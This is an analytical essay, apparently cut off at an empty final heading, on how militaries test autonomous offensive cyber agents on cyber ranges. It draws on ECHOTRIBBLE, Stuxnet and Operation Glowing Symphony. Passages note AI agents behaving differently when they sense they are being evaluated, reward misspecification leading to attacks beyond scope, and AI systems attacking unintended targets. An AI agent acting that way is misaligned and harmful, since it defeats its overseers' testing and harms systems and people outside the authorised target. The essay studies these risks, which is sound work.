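# Testing autonomous offensive cyber tools on cyber ranges and digital twins before use

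## What tests of cyber weapons are for and where they are run

Militaries and intelligence services use software to spy on, disrupt or damage other states' computer networks. Before they use such a tool, they can try it on a copy of the target network, usually on a cyber range, which is an isolated network built for testing, training or rehearsal. The cyber effect is the change they want to cause in the target system, such as disabling a machine or deleting its files. A collateral effect is any change the operation causes in other systems.

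Until recently, either a human operator chose each step during an operation or a programmer wrote the steps in advance. Armed forces now also want agents, which are software that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions. According to *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), a US government research agenda, agents have moved from laboratories and controlled exercises to complex work in both defence and attack. Agents have to be tested differently because nobody can list in advance everything they will try.

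### ECHOTRIBBLE

One current example is US Army Cyber Command's ECHOTRIBBLE programme. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026, The Intercept) describes it from documents that the command circulated to possible contractors. The Army wants agents that move through a network by themselves, find specified targets and "neutralize" them. In answers to contractors' questions, it said that the programme was "primarily focused" on offensive missions and that neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or completely, or deleting it.

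The Army's public notices are vaguer about the tool's purpose but explicit about its autonomy. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, quotes a requirement that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including in networks with no outside connection. In an example on slides from a June event for companies, the software arrives on a laptop, finds other devices nearby and makes versions of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. Companies sent in 65 proposals, five presented theirs in early October, and on 8 October the Army and its contracting partner picked one, whose name they have not published. The slides schedule delivery of a prototype for about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work, but there was still no contract in October, so six months of work would run into the spring of 2027. Antipov (2026), in *Пентагон хочет использовать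 агентов с искусственным интеллектом против врагов*, notes that there is no public evidence of the Army using such agents in real offensive operations.

Much less is public about limits on these tools. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's reporting, mentions "predefined triggers" that let the Army set what the agents attack and where. Beyond that, the Army wants "Self-Directed Behavior", with few reports back, and agents that remove themselves when the task is over. The summary mentions no test plan, and Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent inadvertent damage. Armies rarely publish such plans, so it may have a good one.

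The command's general, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, has been more open about a different set of agents. At a conference in August 2026, he introduced Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people who have been building agents since April, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. Each agent fills one job that a soldier or civilian on a cyber team would otherwise do, such as data engineer or host analyst, and some play the attacker in exercises. Eubank said that humans carry all the risk for now and that the command had not let any agent take on risk by itself. The message was the same in October. According to Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, and for now all work has a human in the loop, meaning that people watch the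 agents and can step in.

Lexington's agents first train and operate in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, where people correct them. The command then lets them into the Army's own part of the Defense Department network and gradually loosens the restrictions. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes Eubank as saying that none "have strayed to this point". This approach is sensible, but it depends on the Army owning the network, where its staff can watch each agent at work and repair what it breaks. They can't do the same for an agent inside an adversary's network that is under orders to report as little as possible. The Army therefore has to learn beforehand, from a copy of the network, what it would otherwise have learned from supervised work on the real one.

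There may be less time for that than the command once expected. Its earlier roadmap, described in the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future*, projected semi-autonomous agents by 2033. National policy now favours speed. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* quotes the White House's March 2026 cyber strategy, which promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence and disruption.

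### What a test has to answer

Suppose an army wants to disable the one server that assigns trucks to loads in an adversary's logistics network, and to keep it down for two days. Before using a cyber tool to do this, its commanders would want to know whether the tool produces that effect, whether it stays within its target, and whether they can stop it.

A tool's effect is harder to test than it looks. In *Operational Exercise Integration Recommendations for DoD Cyber Ranges*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Hwang and Bush (2015) distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its design requirements, from validation, which checks whether it fulfils its purpose. Suppose a tool is designed to take down a depot's server for two days so that trucks can't leave. It passes verification if the server stays down for two days, but it fails validation if the dispatchers can keep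 the trucks moving by using a spare machine or going back to paper for a weekend. To validate the tool, testers need to know how the depot works as well as how the server does.

Hwang and Bush also recommend success criteria, thresholds that a system has to reach in the test. For the logistics tool, one might be that the server goes down within an hour of the order in 19 runs out of 20. They accept refining such criteria as a project matures. That is reasonable for a prototype's speed but not for limits on damage, because a team that can change those limits after a test can set them to allow whatever the tool did.

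It is harder to show that a weapon affects only its target than to show that it has the intended effect. A tester can check the intended effect by looking at one server, but checking for collateral effects requires looking at every machine that shares a login service, a database or a power supply with that server, and the copy of the network has to contain those machines. An agent can also commit a scope violation, which is an action against a system it had no authority to touch. Scope violations and collateral damage can each occur without the other. An agent might search a neighbouring payroll machine on its way to the server without harming it, or it might touch only the server but cut off a civilian hospital whose deliveries the server also scheduled.

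Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security firm, worries about the route an attack takes. Anderson told The Intercept, "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" and gave the example of an American water utility through which the adversary happens to run its own operations. Antipov lists errors that could cause the same problem, such as a misidentified device, a badly chosen route or a trigger condition that is too broad. A test that records only whether the server went down would miss all of these.

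Stopping a tool can mean halting it partway, removing it afterwards, or putting the server back as it was, and a tool may manage one of these but fail at another. ECHOTRIBBLE's requirements make halting especially difficult, because an order to stop may arrive late or never if the software seldom contacts its operators. The tool therefore needs a built-in safeguard, either an expiry time or a condition under which it gives up, and a test has to show that this works when the connection is down and things are already going wrong. Any versions of itself that the software has made for other devices have to stop too. Self-removal at the end of a task can't replace this safeguard, because it relies on the agent judging correctly that the task is over.

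### Simulation, emulation and digital twins

Hwang and Bush give three reasons for using a range when the real network would in principle be a better test: testers cannot get reliable access to the network, they cannot tolerate the collateral risk, or the network is too complex for a controlled experiment. All three apply to an adversary's logistics network, so testers work on a copy, and there are different kinds of copies.

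A simulation is a software model of a network in which actions have calculated results and no real programs run. The logistics server might be a line in a table with the states "up" and "down", and an attempt to disable it might succeed with a probability of 0.8. Simulations are cheap and fast, and an agent can make many thousands of attempts in one. But the simulation's builders choose that probability, and a simulation can't show that the tool crashes on the depot's version of the operating system unless they already knew this and included it.

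Emulation means building a network of virtual or physical machines that run real operating systems and programs. Testers can release the actual tool on it and see what breaks, including things that nobody predicted. This takes time and hardware, and the testers have to restore each machine before the next run. An emulation also contains only what its builders installed. If they left out the backup server because they had never heard of it, the test can appear to go well without showing what the tool would do to that server.

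People often use the term "digital twin" loosely for any detailed copy. Strictly, a digital twin is a model of one particular system that is kept up to date with data from that system. A factory can have a twin of its own production line because sensors on the line continuously send data to the model. A twin of an adversary's network would require continuous access to that network. A copy built from last spring's intelligence is an emulation of the network as it was then.

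The key requirement in each case is fidelity, which is how closely the copy matches its target in the respects that affect an operation's outcome. How much fidelity is enough, and in which respects, depends on what the testers want to learn. To learn whether the tool disables the server, they mainly need the right software on one machine. To learn whether it harms anything else, they need the neighbouring machines, and to learn whether they can stop it, they need the communication links, including their faults.

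### Testing, rehearsing and training

Three different activities take place on ranges, and success in one easily passes for success in another.

Testing a tool means finding out what it does across the range of conditions it may meet. A tester would run the logistics tool against several versions of the server, on busy and quiet networks, with and without defenders present. Mission rehearsal is narrower. A team practises one planned operation on a copy of its target, trying out the people, the timing and the plan along with the software. Expedition Cloud, a Chinese platform known from leaked documents, appears to serve this purpose. Even a perfect rehearsal gives very little evidence of how the same tool would behave in another network, or in the same one after the adversary has replaced some equipment.

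Training an agent means changing it through practice, so the range is part of how the tool gets made. A good score on the range where the agent trained is weak evidence of how it will perform anywhere else. Training can also make earlier test results out of date. When Lexington's agents make a mistake, Eubank told the August conference, "they get taught the way to do it" and train again. This is a good way to improve agents, but retraining produces a different agent, and strictly speaking the earlier results apply only to the old one.

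### Why agents are harder to test

A fixed-logic tool is software whose responses to each condition were written in advance. For example, it might take a set action if the server runs a particular software version, and quit otherwise. Such tools can still be dangerous. NotPetya, the Russian malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017, followed fixed logic. Fixed-logic tools can also be too complex to test in full, since twenty yes-or-no conditions give about a million combinations. But testers can read the code, and if no branch deletes files on a second machine, they can rule out that behavior without running a million tests. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the target network.

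An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no written branches to read. The agent tries an action in a training network, receives a reward or a penalty, and training adjusts it so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. After many thousands of rounds it has a policy, a learned rule for picking the next action from what it observes, usually stored as a large set of numbers in a neural network. The policy may behave oddly in a network unlike those it trained on. The agent has also learned to pursue what the reward measured, which may differ from what its designers intended. If the reward counts only whether the logistics server is offline, an agent that shuts down the whole depot's network scores as well as one that disables the server alone.

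Testers cannot run every case either. An agent that chooses among 30 actions at each of 10 steps has about 590 trillion possible sequences. But designers normally give such an agent a fixed set of actions, which lets testers rule out some behavior. If no action in the set deletes files, the agent cannot delete files, whatever it has learned.

Testers mostly lose that advantage with agents built on language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude. These agents write their own commands and programs, so they can do roughly anything a computer can. They can act differently on two runs of the same task, and they respond to text they come across, which on an adversary's network is text the adversary wrote. They may also recognise or believe that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and in that case good behaviour on the range may not carry over to the operation.

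Operators can tell a language model in plain words to leave everything but one server alone, which nobody can do with a policy made of numbers, but the model then has to interpret the instruction. William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the RAND Corporation, told The Intercept that current public AI lacks the deep knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise when an action is a bad idea. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who also founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told The Intercept that AI systems have already knowingly attacked systems that were not their intended targets. Engineers can regain some certainty by limiting which commands and connections the software around the model will pass on. They control that software completely on a range, but they control much less on an adversary's machine.

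If the software produces a new version of itself for each device it finds, as in the example on the ECHOTRIBBLE slides, some of the code that runs during the operation did not exist at the time of the test. Testers can examine the process that writes the code, but they would have to judge its future output from a sample.

### The American ranges

The best-known US facility for this work is the National Cyber Range, which the Pentagon has since extended to several sites under the name National Cyber Range Complex. The Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range* page, as it stood in October 2016, describes an original facility that could support networks of up to 40,000 nodes and run up to four separate tests simultaneously, each at its own level of secrecy up to Top Secret and beyond. Users could release live malware without restriction because the range was isolated and staff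 wiped all the equipment afterwards. They could also connect their own devices. The range had a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, for testing wireless equipment, and it could imitate parts of the public internet, including web and email servers.

A test there began with meetings where the customer and the range staff decided what to build. The staff then built the network, ran the event, collected data and wrote a report. For the logistics server, the range would supply machines, isolation and instruments, but the customer would have to supply knowledge of the adversary's depot. The staff can build 40,000 nodes to specification, but they cannot tell whether the specification is right. The customer also owns the data, which the range releases only at the customer's request or with its approval. This is one reason outsiders know so little about how offensive tools perform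 in tests.

The Persistent Cyber Training Environment, which the US Army developed for the military's cyber teams, is mainly for preparing people. Teams log in from their own bases to train, alone or together, and to rehearse missions. A good result there is evidence about the team and its plan, so the tool still needs separate tests designed to make it fail. Whoever approves the operation has to accept any uncertainty that remains after those tests.

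## Documented rehearsals of state cyber operations

Almost everything outsiders know about rehearsals of cyber operations comes from anonymous officials, leaked files or heavily redacted declassified papers. From these sources, they can roughly reconstruct two trials that led to real operations, one test on a generator, and two training systems, one Russian and one Chinese. None is known to have involved an agent, so these cases should have been easier to predict than the ones armies face now, but both real operations still brought surprises.

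### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer), damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Centrifuges spin uranium gas very fast to concentrate the part that reactors and bombs can use. Neither the United States nor Israel has admitted making the worm. Accounts of its testing come from two New York Times articles, *Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* (Broad, Markoff and Sanger, 2011) and *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), which relied on anonymous sources for the tests. Symantec, an American security company, and Ralph Langner, who ran a small security company in Hamburg, analyzed the worm's code. This evidence is better because anyone with a copy of the worm could check their work.

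According to Sanger, the Americans first got a small program into Natanz to map the computers that controlled the centrifuges, which took months. For testing, they then needed P-1 centrifuges, the old Pakistani design that Iran used. The United States owned some because Libya had handed over its machines after giving up its nuclear programme in 2003. Officials borrowed them from storage in Tennessee and split the tests among several national laboratories so that even trusted staff wouldn't guess the purpose. Broad and colleagues had earlier reported that the important trials took place at Dimona, Israel's nuclear complex, on machines "virtually identical" to Iran's. Both accounts could be true, since the two countries worked together, but Sanger's later article doesn't mention Dimona.

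The replica was hard to run even with the right machines. When the Tennessee laboratory sent some P-1s to Britain for a general testing programme, they were too crude and temperamental to spin properly. Sources told Avner Cohen, a historian of the Israeli bomb, that Israel mastered the P-1s only with great difficulty. The American tests had "several false starts" before the worm made centrifuges destroy themselves. Near the end of George W. Bush's presidency, officials spread the rubble of a destroyed centrifuge across a table in the White House Situation Room. The tests proved that the code could break that kind of machine, but nobody has published how many runs there were or how many failed, so the success rate can't be compared with what happened at Natanz.

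International inspectors who visited the plant in late 2009 found that the Iranians had taken 984 centrifuges out of service. Langner found a section of the code that seemed designed to command 984 linked machines, and Sanger reports that the Iranians grouped their centrifuges in stands of 164, so six stands make 984. The match is unlikely to be chance. The worm's makers evidently knew the plant's layout, and the physical effect seen in the laboratory evidently also occurred at the plant.

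The worm probably broke fewer centrifuges than the nearly 1,000 reported lost. When a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians shut down whole stands to look for sabotage, and inspectors' cameras showed them carting away machines that had appeared to work. Much of the effect therefore came from the staff's reaction, which no trial on centrifuges could have predicted. The dates are also uncertain. The officials Sanger cited placed the loss in the summer of 2010, but Broad and colleagues had already reported a loss of almost the same size for 2009. There may have been two episodes, or someone may have misremembered one.

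Sources disagree on what Stuxnet achieved. Internal estimates in the Obama administration put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at 18 months to two years, while sceptics pointed out that enrichment had steadily recovered. In Hwang and Bush's terms, the tool passed verification, but people still argue about its validation.

Stuxnet's makers limited where it would do damage. Langner ran the worm on racks of Siemens controllers, the industrial computers used at Natanz, and found that its destructive part acted only when it detected a particular configuration. Symantec's analysts found that it looked for motor drives from two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. Such checks also serve as a safeguard when commanders approve a tool, and they seem to have worked here. The worm spread to India, Indonesia and elsewhere, but Broad and colleagues reported that it did little harm there.

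But those checks did not stop the worm from copying itself. Symantec counted about 100,000 infected machines by the end of September 2010, roughly 40 per cent of them outside Iran. Every infection outside the target was a collateral effect, even if the destructive part never ran. The infections also harmed the attackers by giving security companies the code to study.

The officials in Sanger's account said the worm spread by accident. They told President Obama that an error in the code had let it onto an engineer's computer at Natanz, and that it failed to recognise that its environment had changed when the engineer later connected to the internet. One of them added, "We think there was a modification done by the Israelis." If he was right, the version that spread was not the one the Americans had tested. Obama asked whether the code could do damage outside the plant and got hedged answers,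 so it seems no one in the room had a test result to give him.

Langner rejects the escape story. In his 2013 analysis *To Kill a Centrifuge*, he argued that the worm moved over local networks and on memory sticks, that contractors would naturally have carried it to their other customers, and that it reported newly infected machines to its makers, who must have expected and accepted some spread. Symantec's evidence partly supports him. Its analysts traced the infections they could follow back to five organisations with a presence in Iran, which suggests that the worm started at companies around the plant rather than inside it. They also found limits in the code, including a maximum of three infections per memory stick and a date in June 2012 after which the worm would stop spreading.

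I think Langner is probably right about the route.

The most likely explanation for the surprise in the Situation Room is that Stuxnet's makers expected it to spread, but not as much as it did, or that nobody had told the president. The replicas contained centrifuges and their controllers, and neither newspaper account mentions a test of how the worm would travel with the contractors who went in and out of Natanz. Stuxnet's logic was fixed and its makers could read every line of its code, but they could still be wrong about where it would spread.

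### The Aurora test

The best public evidence that code can wreck heavy machinery comes from a test that was not a rehearsal for an operation. In March 2007, in a test called Aurora, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, working for the US Department of Homeland Security, attacked a 27-ton diesel generator connected to a test grid. CNN broadcast footage of the test that September. In 2014 the department mistakenly released more than 800 pages about the project in response to a request about an unrelated hacking campaign with the same name.

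The test used a real generator, and commands from a computer made it shake, smoke and break down within minutes. The builders of a simulation would have had to assume how much strain the generator could take, which is what the test was meant to find out.

This test demonstrated an effect but did not rehearse a mission, since the engineers controlled both the attack and the site and didn't have to find the generator inside somebody else's network. No publicly known attack has since destroyed a generator in this way, so the result can't be compared with a real operation. The result also doesn't necessarily apply to other generators, because protective equipment and its settings differ from site to site.

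The same laboratory is loosely connected to Stuxnet. By early 2008 it was working with Siemens to find weaknesses in the type of Siemens controller used at Natanz. Siemens told Broad and colleagues that this was routine work to protect its products, and the laboratory would not comment on its classified missions. It is not known whether the findings reached Stuxnet's makers.

### Operation Glowing Symphony

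In November 2016, US Cyber Command and its partners began taking over and wiping the accounts and servers that the Islamic State (ISIS) used to distribute propaganda. Joint Task Force ARES carried out the campaign, called Operation Glowing Symphony. It is the best-documented offensive cyber operation of any state. Journalists at Motherboard and researchers at the National Security Archive, a non-governmental group, obtained the planning files through freedom-of-information requests, and Martelle (2018) arranged them into a timeline in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*. The National Security Archive (2020) later added six documents on how the operation went. For NPR's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS* (2019), reporters interviewed half a dozen people directly involved in the first night.

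The task force practised on real networks, and the released files do not describe a copied one. ISIS kept its material on commercial servers around the world, alongside other people's data, and officials and members of Congress wanted proof that operators could remove the ISIS material without affecting the rest. According to NPR, the task force spent months on small live missions to show that it could do this even on a server that also held something vital, such as hospital records.

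This test has perfect fidelity because it runs on the real server. But it exposes the hospital to the risk it is meant to measure, and it may alert the adversary. A clean result on one company's server is also weak evidence about another company's server. The hosting sites were spread over some 35 countries, according to The Hill's *Anti-ISIS cyber op struggled with issue of notifying allies*.

The operation against ISIS also included ordinary rehearsals. In the Atlantic Council's *The American way of cyber warfare and the case of ISIS*, JD Work, who teaches cyber conflict at the Marine Corps University, lists rehearsal among the formal steps that appear in the files. NPR mentions final rehearsals before the start, but neither source gives details. The operation's leader, a Marine reservist whom NPR calls Neil, recalled that people kept asking whether the plan would work: "Every time, I had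 to say yes, no matter what I thought." His answers were therefore not reliable evidence of how the rehearsals had gone.

The command's own review suggests the rehearsals had not been thorough enough. In a lessons-learned briefing dated 22 November, U.S. Cyber Command (2016) noted that operators had spent time troubleshooting during the mission, and recommended drills and mission rehearsals so that future teams would not have to. On 9 November the operations centre also updated the mission checklist to version 14 while participants were working from version 13, a mismatch that a full rehearsal could catch.

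The operation nearly stopped on the first night when one account required the answer to a security question that nobody had prepared for. Neil feared losing the 20 or 30 targets that came after that account. An analyst at the back of the room had been following the account's owner for a year and knew the answer. If the team had built a copy of the network to rehearse on, it would probably still have missed the problem, because the builders wouldn't have known to include the question.

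The files contain little about collateral effects. U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* lists the collateral effects estimate as "no CEE", which appears to mean that staff expected none. The method behind the estimate is not public. Staff may have drawn on the months of small missions, but the released text does not confirm this.

Approval was not easy, even with an estimate of zero. Each offensive mission needed a legal review, a political and military assessment, a concept of operations, and an assessment of what intelligence the attack might gain or lose. The lawyers did not object, but some other departments and agencies did, and the dispute went to the defence secretary and then to committees of senior officials, who changed the plan. Censors have blacked out most of the reasons, but The Hill, citing the Washington Post, describes a long argument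 over whether to tell allies about attacks on servers in their countries. Ryan Duff, a former Cyber Command tactician, told Motherboard that every operation he saw there went through intense scrutiny across the government.

If officials reviewing a plan change it after the team has rehearsed it, the rehearsal no longer covers the whole operation, and someone has to decide whether the changes are small enough to ignore. The files don't show whether anyone considered that question.

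After 30 days, U.S. Cyber Command scored the operation against thresholds it had set in the plan. It rated two measures amber and the others it evaluated green. It also concluded that its forces had hit only the targets approved for action. This is the closest thing in the public record to a check, after an operation, of whether it stayed within scope. It would be more convincing if someone outside the command had done it.

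These scores measure how well the teams carried out their tasks. The command admitted that it could not easily assess the full impact on ISIS, and recommended that future planners choose measures of effect based on what intelligence was likely to detect. People who knew the internal reports told NPR that most of the media servers were still down after six months. Martelle points to research by Audrey Alexander of George Washington University, who found that English-language extremist activity on Twitter dropped markedly in November 2016 and did not recover by the following April. But ISIS was losing territory at the same time, which would also have hurt its propaganda. Ash Carter, the defence secretary who had overseen the campaign, wrote in 2017 that Cyber Command's work against ISIS had largely disappointed him.

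### Krystal-2V

Knowledge of Russian preparations comes from the Vulkan files, internal documents from the Moscow contractor NTC Vulkan that date from 2016 to 2021. An anonymous source angry about the invasion of Ukraine gave them to a German journalist, and a group of news organisations including The Guardian, Der Spiegel and The Washington Post reported on them in March 2023.

Krystal-2V is a platform for training operators to disrupt rail, air and sea transport. It imitates types of infrastructure, and published reporting does not link it to a copy of any particular railway or port, so it is a system for training rather than mission rehearsal.

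Western intelligence agencies and independent experts judged the files authentic, but that shows only that the contractor wrote them. A specification describes what a customer wanted. The journalists found no proof that Russian forces had used Vulkan's tools in an attack, and no results from exercises on Krystal-2V are public, so the files can't show whether practicing on it helps.

### Expedition Cloud

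The Chinese leak is more informative because it includes parts of the finished system. The files describe Expedition Cloud, a platform built by the company CyberPeace. They turned up on an unsecured server that had apparently collected them from a developer's malware-infected computer. The blog NetAskari published the first analysis, *Critical strike*. Recorded Future News published a fuller account in February 2026, *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure*.

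The client wanted copies of "the real network environments" of China's main opponents around the South China Sea and in Indochina. The platform stores these as templates so staff can set up the same network repeatedly. The templates cover power, energy transmission, transport and smart-home systems. NetAskari adds that the client asked for capacity for 300 users and showed particular interest in network equipment from four American manufacturers.

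In the first stage of an exercise, a reconnaissance group maps the copied network. In the second, an attack group uses the map to plan and carry out an operation. The platform records network traffic, system activity and the operators' decisions in enough detail to replay the whole exercise. The designers treated these logs as the main product, ahead of any skill the operators gained. Analysts can compare different teams or repeated runs on the same template, which makes this the closest case here to a controlled experiment.

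The two accounts differ on whether anyone defends the network. Recorded Future News found no specified role for defenders. NetAskari shows a general layout diagram that includes "red/blue team confrontations", where blue normally means the defending side. Perhaps the platform could host such contests while the client's own exercises scored only the attackers. A team that succeeds on an undefended copy learns that there is a way through the network, but not what happens when an administrator notices something odd and starts disconnecting machines.

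The client's identity is also unclear. NetAskari names the Ministry of Public Security, partly because the files contain contact details for one of its research departments, but the client's brief is a set of photographed pages with no letterhead or signature. Recorded Future News leaves the question open and notes that CyberPeace could have sold the system to several customers. The experts it consulted were highly confident that the files were genuine.

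Allar Vallaots, chief operating officer of the Estonian range that hosts a large NATO exercise, thought the strict separation between parts of the system suggested classified tools, and therefore rehearsal more than training. This is a reasonable inference from the architecture, but nobody has connected an exercise on Expedition Cloud to a real intrusion, and the files don't specify the objectives of any mission. It is also unknown whether the templates resemble their targets, which only someone with access to both could check.

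Vallaots and Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, expect the logs to help automate attacks. Cary called this "the end goal". An agent could learn from such detailed records of many attempts on the same network, and it could practise on the templates. But the reporting describes no agent trained on the logs. Such an agent would also learn the faults of the copies, and if nobody was defending the copies, the logs would include no examples of how a defender responds.

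### Other Chinese ranges

Expedition Cloud followed earlier Chinese work on cyber ranges. In 2018 Li Jianhua, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who runs a laboratory with ties to the Chinese military, published an article on how China should develop them. Li stressed the ability to recreate networks quickly and wanted ranges divided up so that staff could completely destroy sensitive information afterwards. He also suggested using AI to support decisions during range operations. Cary told Recorded Future News that the idea is to break into a network once to map it, practise on a copy, and return later able to move fast.

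Four years later, Cary, then at Georgetown University, surveyed the ranges in *Downrange* (2022). Nineteen of China's 34 provinces had built or were building one, and Cary examined five with clear links to the military or security services. Two of the five offered practice on industrial control systems, the computers that run facilities such as power stations and water plants. Another, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, had a powerful supercomputer and a working relationship with Li.

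Most of this activity is training, research and competitions, much of it for defence. Several cities were building ranges that reproduce their own networks. Officials call these ranges digital twins, and the term can be accurate because a city has constant access to its own network.

The survey reports that in 2019 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology funded Guangzhou University and a military university to develop a method for evaluating how well malware works on a range. This project is closer to weapons testing than the others in the survey, since its purpose was evidently to create a standard way to measure tools rather than to practise with them. The survey gives no results from the project.

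Cary's survey relied on public documents, which can show that a range exists but rarely what people do on it. The survey also gives the later leak less independent support than it may seem to, because Cary helped to interpret the leak, and both Cary and Vallaots read it with Li's article in mind. The leak adds direct evidence that a client ordered copies of foreign infrastructure, whereas in 2022 Cary could say only that the ranges might allow such rehearsals in future.

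### Failed rehearsals, cancelled operations and missing predictions

The way all these cases became public limits what they show. Officials talk about operations they are proud of, and leaks depend on who gets careless or angry. Failed rehearsals appear only in passing, like the centrifuges that would not spin in Britain. No state has published a case in which a tool failed on a range and commanders either dropped it or used it anyway.

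Cancelled operations are just as hard to find. A former intelligence official told Sanger, "We've considered a lot more attacks than we have gone ahead with." Officials may have dropped some because a test went badly, and others because of diplomacy or a change of president. Outsiders don't know which, so they can't tell how often testing changes a decision.

The most useful missing document would be a comparison of what planners predicted with what happened. U.S. Cyber Command has at least some of the material for one. A slide in its *Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* is headed "Initial Expectations", but censors have removed everything under the heading. In the 30-day assessment, the planners' forecast of a significant impact on ISIS media is followed by "however" and another deletion.

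Stuxnet and Glowing Symphony both followed successful trials, and both mostly did what their planners wanted. The total number of operations that followed successful trials is unknown, so these two cases don't show how often such operations succeed.

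## How a copy of a target network is made and where it goes wrong

A state that wants to rehearse against a network it doesn't own has to build the copy from intelligence, and errors can enter at every step. Aybar's *Developing Simulated Cyber Attack Scenarios Against Virtualized Adversary Networks* (2017), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis sponsored by Marine Forces Cyber Command, is one of the few detailed public accounts of how to build one. Aybar, a US Navy lieutenant, wrote that forces often carry out offensive cyber operations without being able to test them first on a realistic model of the adversary's network.

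### Deciding what to copy

Reconnaissance draws on public records, human sources, intercepted communications and scans of the network itself. It finds only what is visible from the collector's position. A machine behind a firewall, or one that staff switch on only at the end of the month, may never show up. Reconnaissance can also pick up decoy machines that defenders set out to attract intruders. If nobody recognises a decoy, the builders will copy it as if it were a working server.

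Builders record the findings in an inventory. For each machine at the logistics depot, it would list the address, the operating system and its version, the running programs, the user accounts and the security software. Aybar also includes password rules and physical locks. Where information is missing, builders make assumptions, which Aybar warns could significantly weaken the model. People can also mistake these assumptions for findings later. If someone guesses that the depot's router runs the manufacturer's current software and enters the version number without marking it as a guess, two months later it looks like any other entry.

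Aybar suggests a better way to handle the blanks, in which a program repeats the same attack on many versions of the copy, changing an unknown setting each time. The number of versions grows quickly, since ten unknown settings with three possible values each make 59,049. But even a sample of them would show which unknowns affect the operation, and collectors could then look for those. This doesn't help with a setting nobody thought to list.

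The builders then have to decide how much of the inventory to copy. Many networks have hundreds or thousands of devices, and Aybar notes that a team in the field would have to give up either detail or size. Hwang and Bush want ranges to offer the "right fidelity in the right place at the right time". This is good advice but hard to follow, because someone has to choose the right places before the test, and the test is partly meant to identify them. If the builders leave the depot's payroll machine out of the copy to save work, the test cannot detect harm to payroll.

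### Machines

The next choice is between physical machines and virtual ones, which imitate computers in software. Virtual machines can run the same software as the originals. For example, *COHORT* (2026) presents an emulated company network that runs equipment makers' own device software.

Virtual machines are also easy to copy. Aybar describes a Carnegie Mellon training platform that creates many different servers from one disk image to save storage. However, a mistake in the image appears in every server made from it.

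Specialised equipment is harder to imitate. Dwyer, Moog and colleagues write in *On the Use and Strategic Implications of Cyber Ranges in Military Contexts* that dedicated hardware can still be important for copying proprietary systems, though it is expensive and inflexible. Builders who can afford only a few real controllers must imitate the rest, and an imitation may respond faster than the real device or accept a command the real one would refuse.

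### Users, defenders and outside services

Without users, a copied network carries less traffic than the real one. Aybar wants the copy to carry ordinary traffic because congestion can slow or block a tool that works well on an idle network. Builders can either write programs that imitate users or replay recorded traffic. Hwang and Bush point out that even a realistic recording can't respond to events during the test. If the tool slowed the depot's server, real dispatchers would try again, complain or restart it, but the recorded traffic would continue unchanged.

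Defenders are even harder to copy. Aybar lists unknowns such as how the adversary's detection software works, whether its staff actively hunt for intruders, and how skilled those staff are, which can vary over a day or a month. The thesis proposes ratings from one to ten for qualities such as an attack's skill and stealth, which the software would use to work out whether the attack gets past the defences. The test result then depends on the rating given to the depot's night shift, and nobody can know the right number.

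The depot's server may also depend on outside services, such as a login provider, a mapping service or a supplier's ordering system. The builders can't connect an isolated range to any of these, so they write stand-ins. A stand-in that always responds promptly hides the failures that a slow or missing response would cause. Stand-ins also hide collateral effects, such as the disruption to a real supplier when the depot's orders don't arrive.

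### Instruments

Finally, the builders add instruments to record what happens, and these can change the result. Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from 10k Experiments to Compare Virtual and Physical Testbeds*, found that their experiments ran 5 to 13% faster with the instruments switched off. That hardly matters when testing whether a server stays down for two days, but it could matter when testing a tool that depends on timing.

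Instruments may also fail just when testers need them. For example, a monitoring program on the depot's server may stop working properly when the tool disables the server. Hwang and Bush recommend using a simple "heartbeat" signal to measure whether a service is down, because the signal's absence is informative. They also want a log of the coordinator's decisions during the test, because analysts can't tell valid runs from invalid ones without it.

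AI has made some of this construction much faster. In *RangeFactory* (2026), agents prepared parts from collections of software with known flaws, and the system combined them into 1,840 candidate ranges, of which 1,148 passed validation. Setting up a candidate and running the first check took about 16 minutes on average. But these were generic networks, not copies of a particular target. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that automatically generated ranges can be "structurally correct but substantively limited", and finds that people still need to review them. Faster assembly helps planners who want to test many versions of a copy, but they still have to find out what is in the adversary's depot.

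### Four gaps

The copy differs from the target in four ways. Collectors never observed some parts, such as a backup server that starts only when the main one fails. They observed others wrongly, perhaps by taking a decoy for a working machine. The adversary has changed other parts since the collectors looked. The builders left some parts out on purpose, such as the payroll machine.

Each kind of gap needs a different remedy. Collecting the data again will correct an outdated entry, but it may repeat a wrong one if collectors use the same method, so wrong entries need a second, independent source. Builders can restore something they left out and see whether the test result changes. Parts of the network that nobody has observed are the hardest to deal with because they appear on no list, but planners can at least count the new machines found in each round of reconnaissance. If the latest round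 still found several, there are probably more.

### Forty components

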